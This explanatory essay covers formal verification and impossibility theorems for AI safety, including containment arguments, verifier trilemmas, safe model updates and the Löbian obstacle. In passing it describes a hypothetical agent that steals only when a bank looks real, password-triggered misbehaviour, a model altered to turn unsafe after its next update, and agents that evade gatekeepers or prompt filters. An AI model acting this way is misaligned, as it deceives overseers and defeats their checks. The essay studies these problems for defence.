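A verifier can have bugs, like any other program. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One new tool gave 955 such answers, most of which seem to come from a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, but the winner also gave one. The true answer is usually unknown, so the organisers generally notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof counts as a success.

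To catch such errors, the designers built some of the problems with counterexamples hidden from the standard search methods. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs that an independent program can check. The leading competition for neural networks doesn't yet require tools to produce such proofs, though its organisers aim to require them in the longer term.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers' proofs apply to arithmetic on exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed the software version and the processor type. They also gave full points for counterexamples that miss the output condition by a tiny amount, but did not count them as refutations. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases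 still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic, so Fetzer's distinction between a program and a running machine applies even to basic operations such as multiplication.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

These methods face a problem of size when applied to language models. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, Leike estimated that just stating the theorem for GPT-3 would take at least 175 gigabytes. A proof also has to cover all possible inputs, most of which are random noise. Leike suggested understanding what every neuron does and using that knowledge to write a much more compact proof.

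In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, and compared 102 ways of proving a lower limit on each model's accuracy. The most obvious proof runs the model on every possible list. If there are 64 possible numbers and four in each list, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. The resulting limit equals the model's true accuracy, but the method is impractical for anything larger.

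Someone who knows how the model works has less to check. If the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check those two steps separately and combine the results. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. This is encouraging for Leike's suggestion. The length and tightness of a proof can also serve as a measure of how well somebody understands a network.

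A trained network contains many small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof can't cover each one separately, so it has to allow for the worst case in all of them, and these worst cases add up from step to step. In a network with a hundred layers instead of one, the final limit could easily be too weak to be useful.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposes dealing with such errors through *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu describe these arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Suppose 100 errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case they add up to 1, but if they are independent and average zero, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

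The estimate is far more useful than the worst case, but it is no longer a guarantee, because someone may later notice that the errors are connected and have to revise it. This is a serious concern for an agent like Patient, which steals only when the bank looks real. The same signal triggers all of its many small departures from honest behaviour, so a heuristic argument that omitted the signal would badly underestimate the danger.

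In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular words that are too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling, and methods that search for inputs likely to produce the rare word did better still. So at least in that test, looking for failures was more effective than reasoning about the network's internals.

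### AI that finds proofs

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of highly specialised work, but AI is changing that. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with machine-checked proofs. Tegmark's results on verified programs show the same trend in software. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for it.

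Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme around this prospect, with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The plan in 2024 was for advanced AI to help people build world models and specifications, and then to produce solutions with proofs that a gatekeeper could check. The programme targeted areas such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good models and a better plan would save a lot of money. This is a sensible place to start, though success there would be little evidence that the approach works in settings where nobody has a good model.

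Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the right specification equally easier to write. Before AlphaProof could start, people translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to automate this step too. One AI would translate mathematical texts into formal statements while another tried to prove them, and each success would provide training data for both. If a translated statement can be proved and is useful for the same things as the original, that is good evidence that the translation was right.

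This evidence is much weaker for safety rules, because a bad rule is often easier to prove. "Every transfer has an approval on record by the end of the day" is easier to satisfy than "every transfer has an earlier approval", so a system rewarded for producing rules it can prove would tend to choose the first, which allows the $51,800 payment. Inferring the rule from existing software, another of their suggestions, has a similar weakness. If the old payment program accepted late approvals, the new specification may well accept them too, and the new program will then provably contain the old mistake.

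AI can still help a great deal with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise drafts and find cases where two drafts give different results. An assistant could show the directors the $51,800 payment, explain that only one draft allows it, and ask which draft they want. That question is far easier than judging a page of temporal logic. But while a proof checker can reject a bad proof without help, checking a specification this way depends on the directors' answers, and they can answer only for the cases that someone thinks to show them.

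## Impossibility theorems and what they rule out

Impossibility theorems show that some verification tasks have no general method, however good AI becomes at finding proofs. Since 2021, several papers have applied such theorems to AI and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence, or that nobody can certify alignment. The underlying mathematics is mostly sound, but nearly all of it shows only that no single verifier can give the right answer about every possible system. A company with one payments agent needs a verifier that is right about just that agent.

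### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is unsolvable. No single program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

Suppose somebody had written a program, Halts, that could always tell whether a given program would finish on a given input. It would then be easy to write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program *P* and uses Halts to find out whether *P* would finish when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will finish, and finishes if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

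In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, and that some programs have and others lack. No verifier can decide such a property correctly for every program. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a verifier *V* could do it for the property "never sends unauthorised money".
2. A program that runs forever without any outside effect has this property. Choose another program, *Q*, that lacks it.
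3. Take any program *P* and input *x*, and write a new program that first runs *P* on *x* with no outside effects, then does whatever *Q* does.
4. If *P* never finishes, the new program never does anything, so it has the property. If *P* finishes, the new program goes on to behave like *Q* and sends unauthorised money.

*V*'s output for the new program would therefore show whether *P* halts. No program can always determine that, so *V* can't exist. If the program that does nothing lacks the property, the same argument works with a *Q* that has it.

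The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a hypothetical procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides whether a program *R* will harm people when run on data *D*. For a superintelligence, *D* might describe the whole state of the world. A second procedure, Control, blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

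Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then harms people. The program does harm exactly when the computation finishes, so a Harm function that was always correct would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence can carry out any computation a computer can, and conclude that total containment is impossible.

"Containment" here means that a control blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. A computer locked in a metal cage and never switched on is contained in the ordinary sense but not in this one, because its harmless runs are blocked too. The theorem doesn't rule out a control that blocks every run it can't show to be harmless.

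Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that the same restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want for problems like epidemics and poverty. This is probably their best argument, but it is about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. It also overlooks the option of restricting what a system does without restricting what it computes, as the company's payment gate does.

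They add that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Every system, or this system

Rice's theorem rules out only a general method for determining whether any given agent is safe. It still allows a company to prove that its own agent is safe, and even allows a proof for every safe agent that anyone ever builds.

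Individual programs can still be very hard to verify. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸ or proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify this program, even though it is only a few lines long. A proof of the conjecture would make the program easy to certify.

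For any set of axioms, there are also safe programs that those axioms can't prove safe. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms and sends money to a stranger if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never sends money. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list them. These axioms therefore can't prove that the program is safe, though stronger axioms can.

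*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws the much stronger conclusion from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Some questions about such a system may well have no general answer, but that doesn't rule out predicting important things about it. The proof about the payments agent's gate would still hold even if the agent were also searching for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture.

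Ordinary software is usually provable in practice because programmers write code they can understand. This is less reassuring for neural networks, because ordinary training selects networks that score well without favouring those that are easy to prove things about.

### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) study a verifier that must decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They avoid defining human values by assuming they already have a judge, a program *J*(*i*, *o*) that returns "true" if output *o* is acceptable for input *i*. The AI is aligned if its outputs pass the judge for every input.

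No verifier can correctly determine, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned. For any proposed verifier, one could build an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on the AI's own code and then does the opposite of the result, acting misaligned if the result is "aligned" and aligned if the result is "misaligned". The standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same argument, with "halts" in place of "aligned".

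The impossibility result of Melo and colleagues concerns arbitrary AIs, so they conclude that people should build aligned systems from the ground up instead of trying to certify whatever AI training happens to produce. The builder starts with a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and a finite set of operations proved to preserve it. Any system built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

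Their main example is the property of always finishing. An ordinary neural network always produces an output, because it has a finite number of layers and each does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has *L* bits, somebody could in principle run the judge on the output for each of the 2*ᴸ* possible inputs. It takes far less computation to run the judge only on the outputs the network actually produces, and replace any that fail with a default output that the judge accepts. The company's gate does roughly this, with "pay nothing" as the default.

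The guarantee can disappear when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent. An earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains that the loop may never end, and that a judge of single outputs doesn't cover the whole sequence. They suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes it decidable whether the system is aligned but, as they acknowledge, doesn't make it aligned.

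Their recipe is logically correct, but it depends on operations that preserve alignment, which are much harder to find than operations that preserve halting. For example, suppose one component pays any invoice below $10,000 without asking a manager, and another splits long invoices into shorter ones. Each may be harmless alone, but together they can pay a $50,000 invoice that no manager has seen. The recipe therefore requires a proof that each way of combining components is safe, and nobody has a set of components and operations that guarantees the resulting system "serves the company well".

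### Does it help that computers are finite?

Turing's and Rice's proofs assume unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many states, so any question about its behaviour is decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues point out that the checking computer would have to be much larger than the one it checks, and a still larger computer would have to check that one.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that treating machines as finite doesn't make alignment verifiable. The static half of the argument covers systems that don't change, and a separate theorem covers systems that modify themselves. For unlimited inputs, the static half relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's result that some true statements are unprovable in any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic and whose axioms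 a program can list. For finite machines, it uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

The proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem uses the fact that a single sentence of formal logic can describe a finished computation. The sentence describes a table in which the first row shows the machine's starting state, each later row follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and some row shows the machine halting. Such a finite table exists exactly when the machine halts. If the machine never halts, the sentence's negation is true of every finite table.

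If a program could list every sentence that is true of all finite structures, the sentence corresponding to each machine that never halts would eventually appear on the list. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running a machine while checking the list, because either the machine would halt or its sentence would appear. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can produce the list.

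Gumbau Mezquita uses this to reply to Melo and colleagues. Restricting AI to finite machines that halt makes it possible, in principle, to check any one of them, but it doesn't provide a general method for certifying that a safety property holds across all possible finite machines. Even checking one machine can take an enormous amount of computation. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, but too many for anyone to work through.

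The reply is correct about general methods, but a company doesn't need a general method, because it runs its agent on particular computers. A single proof can also cover infinitely many finite cases, such as a proof that a program sorts lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is compatible with such proofs and rules out only a procedure that would find one for every true sentence.

Gumbau Mezquita also draws too strong a conclusion from the assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory cannot be solved in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential time. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

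### Why checking ordinary networks can be slow

Verification can be hard even for a simple network that always finishes. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking simple properties of networks made of max(0, *z*) neurons is NP-complete, even when the inputs are bounded. Agarwal (2026) cites this theorem in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Every known method for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

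It is easy to see where the difficulty comes from, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the task is to choose "true" or "false" for many variables so that a list of conditions all hold, such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₃ is true". Let each variable be an input between 0 for "false" and 1 for "true". The network can compute

1 − max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃),

which is 0 if the choice breaks the condition and 1 if it satisfies it. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network also computes

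*x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1)

for each input, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. Its output is the sum of the condition values minus the sum of these penalties. With *m* conditions, the output can reach *m* exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output stays below *m* could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the worst case. The leading verifiers settled most of the problems in the 2026 competition, and few networks are deliberately built to encode a hard problem. But this result is a good reason not to expect a verifier that is fast on every network.

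### At most two out of three

Agarwal combines several such results into what the paper calls a trilemma. A verifier can have any two of the properties of being sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. "Tractable" means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

The argument has two theorems. The semantic theorem uses Katz's result and Rice's theorem to show that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. The statistical theorem is meant to show that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it can check only finitely many inputs in the time available.

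A very simple family of systems illustrates the statistical theorem. Each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and takes an input *x* between 0 and 1:

*f*_θ(*x*) = 1 if *x* > θ, and 0 otherwise.

A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. So the system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 isn't. The two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a verifier that tries only inputs outside that gap can't tell them apart.

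From this, Agarwal works out how many good systems a sound verifier must reject. Suppose it tries *n* inputs. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 intervals, and at least one interval has a width of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. Put the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that interval. All the systems with θ inside the interval then give identical answers, so a sound verifier must reject them all. The aligned ones fill half the interval, so the verifier wrongly rejects a range of systems with a width of at least

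1/(2(*n* + 1)).

With nine evenly spaced inputs from 0.1 to 0.9, this is 0.05. If the boundary is at 0.05, the verifier has to reject every aligned system.

### Testing the proof

The proof of the statistical theorem has a serious gap. It assumes that a verifier must give the same verdict on any two systems that answer its queries identically. This is true only if queries are the verifier's sole source of information about a system. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system as its input, so it can also read the system's parameter, θ. A verifier that compares θ with 0.05 is sound, complete and extremely fast.

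Even a verifier limited to queries can do far better than the formula suggests. It presumably knows that the boundary is at 0.05, so it can query that input. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the verifier rejects the system, which is a mistake only if θ is exactly 0.05. The formula applies only if the verifier chooses all its inputs in advance and someone places the boundary afterward. A verifier that chooses each input based on the previous answer can halve the range containing θ with every query, narrowing it to 1/512 after nine queries.

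Querying is still not a good way to certify a language model. A model may misbehave only when it sees a particular password, and a verifier that doesn't know the password can't narrow down which prompts to try. Like Santos-Grueiro's result about agents that recognise tests, the theorem is a fair warning to an outside auditor who can only send prompts, but it doesn't apply to someone who has the weights.

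The trilemma still holds, because the semantic theorem is enough by itself. Saying that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable is logically the same as saying that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, since both mean that no verifier has all three properties. The theorem depends on P ≠ NP for ordinary networks, but needs no such assumption for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, are not in the second group.

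The paper also claims, incorrectly, that the two barriers are independent, so that the statistical one would remain even if P = NP. In that case, a verifier that reads the weights could check the properties Katz studied in polynomial time, and the statistical barrier would remain only for verifiers that can't see the weights.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of 32 hidden neurons, which was meant to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A verifier that passes ranges of values through the network certified up to 49% of the region but failed at 64% and above. The paper treats this as the gap that the statistical theorem guarantees. But the theorem doesn't cover this verifier, which uses the network's weights, and passing ranges through a network is known to give loose limits. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property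 may be false somewhere in the region, in which case failing to certify it was correct.

### Rejecting some good systems

A company that accepts the trilemma must give up one property. Without soundness, the test could pass a misaligned agent, which is what it was meant to prevent. Without tractability, the test may not finish in the company's lifetime. Giving up completeness often does little harm, because the company can reject any number of good agents as long as it finds one that passes.

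Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let *P* be the set of all permitted programs and *O* the smaller set that a gatekeeper is obliged to let through. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

such that some procedure can always decide whether a program is in *A*. It can then meet every obligation and admit nothing forbidden, without having to classify every program correctly. The verifier in eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, works in this way. It admits the programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

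How many safe programs a verifier rejects depends on its rule. The simplest rule admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, even in parts that never run. When Pérez-Acle applied this rule to every possible model of a tiny machine, it admitted no unsafe models, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A verifier this crude could reject nearly all safe large AI systems, so the trilemma leaves much room for better verifiers.

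### The finite rulebook

The main theorem in Pérez-Acle's paper concerns an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Both are finite, and every verdict has to come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The question is whether the two rulebooks can cover all programs between them. For three natural rules they can't:

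| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

A finite log can show that a program has sent money to a stranger, but it can't show that a program never will, because the next entry might be the payment. It also can't show that a program will never answer a request, because a program that hasn't answered yet may still do so.

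Every sound rulebook for permitting programs under the "never" rule also fails to permit some safe program not much longer than the rulebook's own checking code. This program searches for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't accept such evidence, because the program would then find it and perform the forbidden action. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe.

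The argument above proves that the program is safe, provided the rulebook is sound. A new, longer rulebook could include that program, but it would then miss a different safe one. Every rulebook misses some safe program, but the argument does not produce a program that every rulebook misses.

A time limit makes the rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run a program for the permitted number of steps and observe the result. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that, because a program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and do the opposite of the prediction before time runs out. Pérez-Acle built programs like this against eight gatekeepers, and only the one that used the entire time limit gave correct verdicts. Randomness doesn't help, because any randomised checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program can be turned into one that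 is always right.

Programs that defeat a safety check hardly ever arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. The difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the check. These results are reassuring for most software, but less so for code written by a capable agent with a reason to evade the check. Even then, a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't prove safe will not let an unsafe program through, and the agent's efforts would only get more of its programs rejected.

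The company's gate avoids this problem because it only has to check a finite set of records for an existing approval, rather than predict anything.

### Filtering harmful text

The gate works partly because checking a payment is much easier than doing the agent's job. Filters for harmful requests don't always have this advantage. Sarah Ball and colleagues showed in 2025, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that models can exist for which no efficient prompt filter works. A harmful request could be hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless request. They also describe a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is intractable. These results show that such models can exist, but they don't rule out every useful filter. A filter could refuse all prompts that contain puzzles it can't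 solve, though it would also refuse some harmless prompts.

### How well established the theorems are

The papers by Alfonseca et al., Melo et al. (2025 version) and Katz et al. are peer-reviewed, while those by Agarwal, Gumbau Mezquita and Pérez-Acle are single-author preprints. The preprints build on classical theorems that mathematicians have checked for decades, so the lack of review matters mainly for their new results, such as Agarwal's claim of two independent barriers.

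| Result | What it assumes | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs with unlimited memory; a property of behaviour that some have and others lack | A verifier that is right about every program | Proofs about particular programs |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | A superintelligence that can carry out any computation | A control that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one | A control that also blocks some harmless runs |
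| Melo and colleagues | An arbitrary AI and a computable judge of its outputs | A general test of whether an AI always satisfies the judge | Systems built from proved parts; replacing outputs that the judge rejects |
| Katz and colleagues | Networks of max(0, *z*) neurons; P ≠ NP | A sound and complete verifier that is fast on every such network | Slow verifiers, incomplete ones, and fast answers on many networks |
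| Agarwal, trilemma | P ≠ NP, or systems that can carry out any computation | A verifier that is sound, complete and tractable | Any two of the three |
| Agarwal, coverage gap | A verifier that only makes queries, chosen in advance without regard to the boundary | Missing less than 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the parameter range in the worst case | Reading the parameters; choosing queries with the boundary in mind |
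| Gumbau Mezquita, static half | Unlimited inputs, or all possible finite machines | A general method for certifying safety across them | Checking one fixed finite machine, perhaps very slowly; proving one property of many machines |
| Pérez-Acle | Programs with no limit on time or memory; finite evidence for each verdict | A pair of rulebooks that classifies every program correctly | Rulebooks that omit some safe programs; checks while the program runs |
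| Ball and colleagues | Standard cryptographic assumptions; a filter with less computing power than the model | An efficient prompt filter that works for every model | Filters that refuse some harmless prompts; safeguards inside the model |

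## Guarantees that last while the system changes

A proof about a trained network covers one set of weights. The company that owns the payments agent will retrain it when suppliers change their invoices, replace the underlying model when a better one comes out, and perhaps let it rewrite its own code. Each change produces a new system that the original proof doesn't cover. A guarantee is *persistent* if it also covers these successors.

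The company could check every new version from scratch, and probably should if the agent changes twice a year. This gets much harder when new versions arrive every day, or when the system helps write its own successor.

### Safety as an invariant

An *invariant* is a property that is true at the start and that every permitted change preserves. If *I*(*x*) means that version *x* has the property, the company has to establish

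*I*(*x*₀), and *I*(*x*) ⟹ *I*(*x′*) for every permitted change from *x* to *x′*.

Every later version then has the property too, however many there are, and nobody needs to know in advance what they will look like.

A useful invariant for the payments agent is that every route to the bank passes through the gate, and that the gate runs the code the company verified. Retraining the agent on this year's invoices changes the network's weights but not the gate or the connections, so the invariant still holds, and so does the payments rule under the proof's other assumptions. The same is true if the company switches to another developer's model.

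Suppose the agent also maintains the company's software, and it adds a faster connection to the bank for small payments. The gate's code is unchanged and the proof about it is still valid, but some payments no longer go through the gate. The list of permitted changes therefore has to exclude new routes to the bank, or require a new proof for each one.

Retraining might still break a rule that depends on the weights, such as one about flagging suspicious invoices.

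### Tests before an update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that thorough tests of a network can't guarantee how it will behave after a small update. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still react very differently to the same training step.

A network with two weights is enough to see why. It multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. In one network both weights are 1. In the other, *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1. Both return their input unchanged, so no test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a single example with input 1 and target 1.1, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.1. The training rule changes each weight in proportion to the other one:

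| | Weights before | Weights after | Input multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 1 and 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unbalanced network | 10 and 0.1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

Larger networks have far more of this freedom. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can use it to choose a forbidden answer that the network will give only after the update, even if the update data is unrelated to that answer.

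They also trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B to behave well until its next update. On a set of harmful requests, an automated judge rated 95.4% of the altered model's responses safe, compared with 97.5% for the ordinary model. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, the ordinary model scored 97.3% and the altered one 8.5%. A step on school mathematics problems lowered the altered model's score only to 92.3%.

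Bakman and colleagues produced this behaviour deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. Their theorem also covers only input-output tests run before the update. Anyone who can read the weights in the table can see the difference immediately, and anyone can test the network again after the update.

### A region of safe weights

Developers can sometimes prove something about an update before they know what it will be. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weights around the current ones and prove that every network in the region meets the specification. Developers can then train with any method and data, and if the new weights fall outside the region, move them to the nearest point inside.

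The one-neuron invoice checker, which flags an invoice when 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1 exceeds 0.5, can illustrate this. Take the invoice with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, and let the 2 vary between 1.7 and 2.3, the 1 in front of *x*₂ between 0.6 and 1.4, and the 0.1 between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible score is

1.7 × 0.5 − 1.4 × 0.2 + 0 = 0.57,

so every network in this box flags the invoice. If retraining lowers the first weight to 1.2, the company sets it back to 1.7. Being in the box is an invariant, and if there are several requirements, the company can use the overlap of their boxes.

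Finding the largest safe region is intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for boxes and other simple shapes. They tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages, where it did at least as well as the usual ways of stopping a network from forgetting earlier tasks. But the region may be too small for the network to learn anything new. The guarantee also doesn't cover invoices of a kind the company has never received, because the specification in these tests was average accuracy on earlier tasks.

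### A small risk, many times over

If nobody can prove that a change preserves safety, each change carries some risk. Suppose every new generation of a system has an independent 1% chance of losing the property. The chance that all of the first 50 generations keep it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Over 500 generations it is more than 99%.

For good behaviour to last for ever, the risk has to shrink. If generation *n* fails with probability *pₙ*, always below 1, the chance that no generation ever fails is

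(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If failures are independent, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. If the 1% risk halves with each generation, the sum is 2% and the chance of never failing is 98.0%. Even if failures aren't independent, the total risk is at most the sum.

If the risk instead falls to a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on, the risks add up to infinity and a failure is certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. The chance of failure is 4.4% over 50 generations and 13% over a million, and it reaches one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ generations. A company would do better to add up the risk over the generations it expects to run than to check whether an infinite sum converges.

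Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions for safe self-improvement. The risks must add up to a finite number, and the gate's chances of accepting a good change must add up to infinity. Without the second condition, a gate that rejects everything would qualify. The paper calls a system that meets the first condition "almost surely safe", which is too strong, because the system whose risk halves each time meets it and still has a 2% chance of failing.

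The two conditions conflict when a gate classifies changes as safe or unsafe by their features. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A threshold strict enough to admit only one in a million unsafe changes admits only about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 in a million for a gate that requires proof, which assumes that the gate can prove half of the safe changes safe. The general theorem covers risks that fall as fast as 1/*nᵖ* for some *p* above 1, but it does not cover some slower schedules with finite sums.

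In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a proof-based gate accepted 35% of the safe changes. The guarantee that it would accept no unsafe ones depended on estimated constants, so it was not proven. The gate accepts only changes that keep the system's weights within a set distance of weights already shown to be safe. A system could make thousands of such changes and still be very close to where it started, unless someone proves that a new region around its latest version is safe.

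### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a system that would change itself only when it had proved that the change would help. It runs an ordinary program alongside a search for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the machine's code, hardware, surroundings and utility function, which is the quantity it is supposed to maximise. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the search.

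Such a machine has to pass up some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 on a test and 0 if it doesn't. To prove that a new program is better than the current one, the machine has to prove that the current one scores 0. If the current program runs forever without an answer, that means proving that it never stops, and no sound proof system can do this for every program that runs forever. A machine that requires proof therefore misses infinitely many real improvements. It may perform worse as a result, but it doesn't let a bad change through.

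A badly chosen utility function is a greater danger, because the machine could then prove its way to paying forged invoices with extraordinary promptness.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A self-modifying system that relies on proof faces another difficulty when it tries to approve a successor like itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

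Suppose the payments agent makes a payment only after proving, in a proof system *T*, that the payment is safe. It plans to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The agent can't examine every payment the successor will make, so it tries a general argument: the successor will make a payment only if *T* proves it safe, and whatever *T* proves is true, so every payment will be safe.

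The agent can't prove the middle step in *T*. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem applies to any consistent system, such as *T*, that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. It shows that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", it also proves *S*. So if *T* could prove that implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including that it is safe to send the company's money to a stranger.

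To begin the proof, let *S* be "it is safe to send the money to a stranger", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*".

1. Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *G*, then *S*".
2. If *T* proves *G*, it also proves that it proves *G*, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together, *T* proves *S*. This reasoning can take place inside *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *G*, then *T* proves *S*".
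3. Combining this with the original supposition, *T* proves "if *T* proves *G*, then *S*". But that is equivalent to *G*, so *T* proves *G*.
4. *T* therefore also proves that it proves *G*, and *S* follows.

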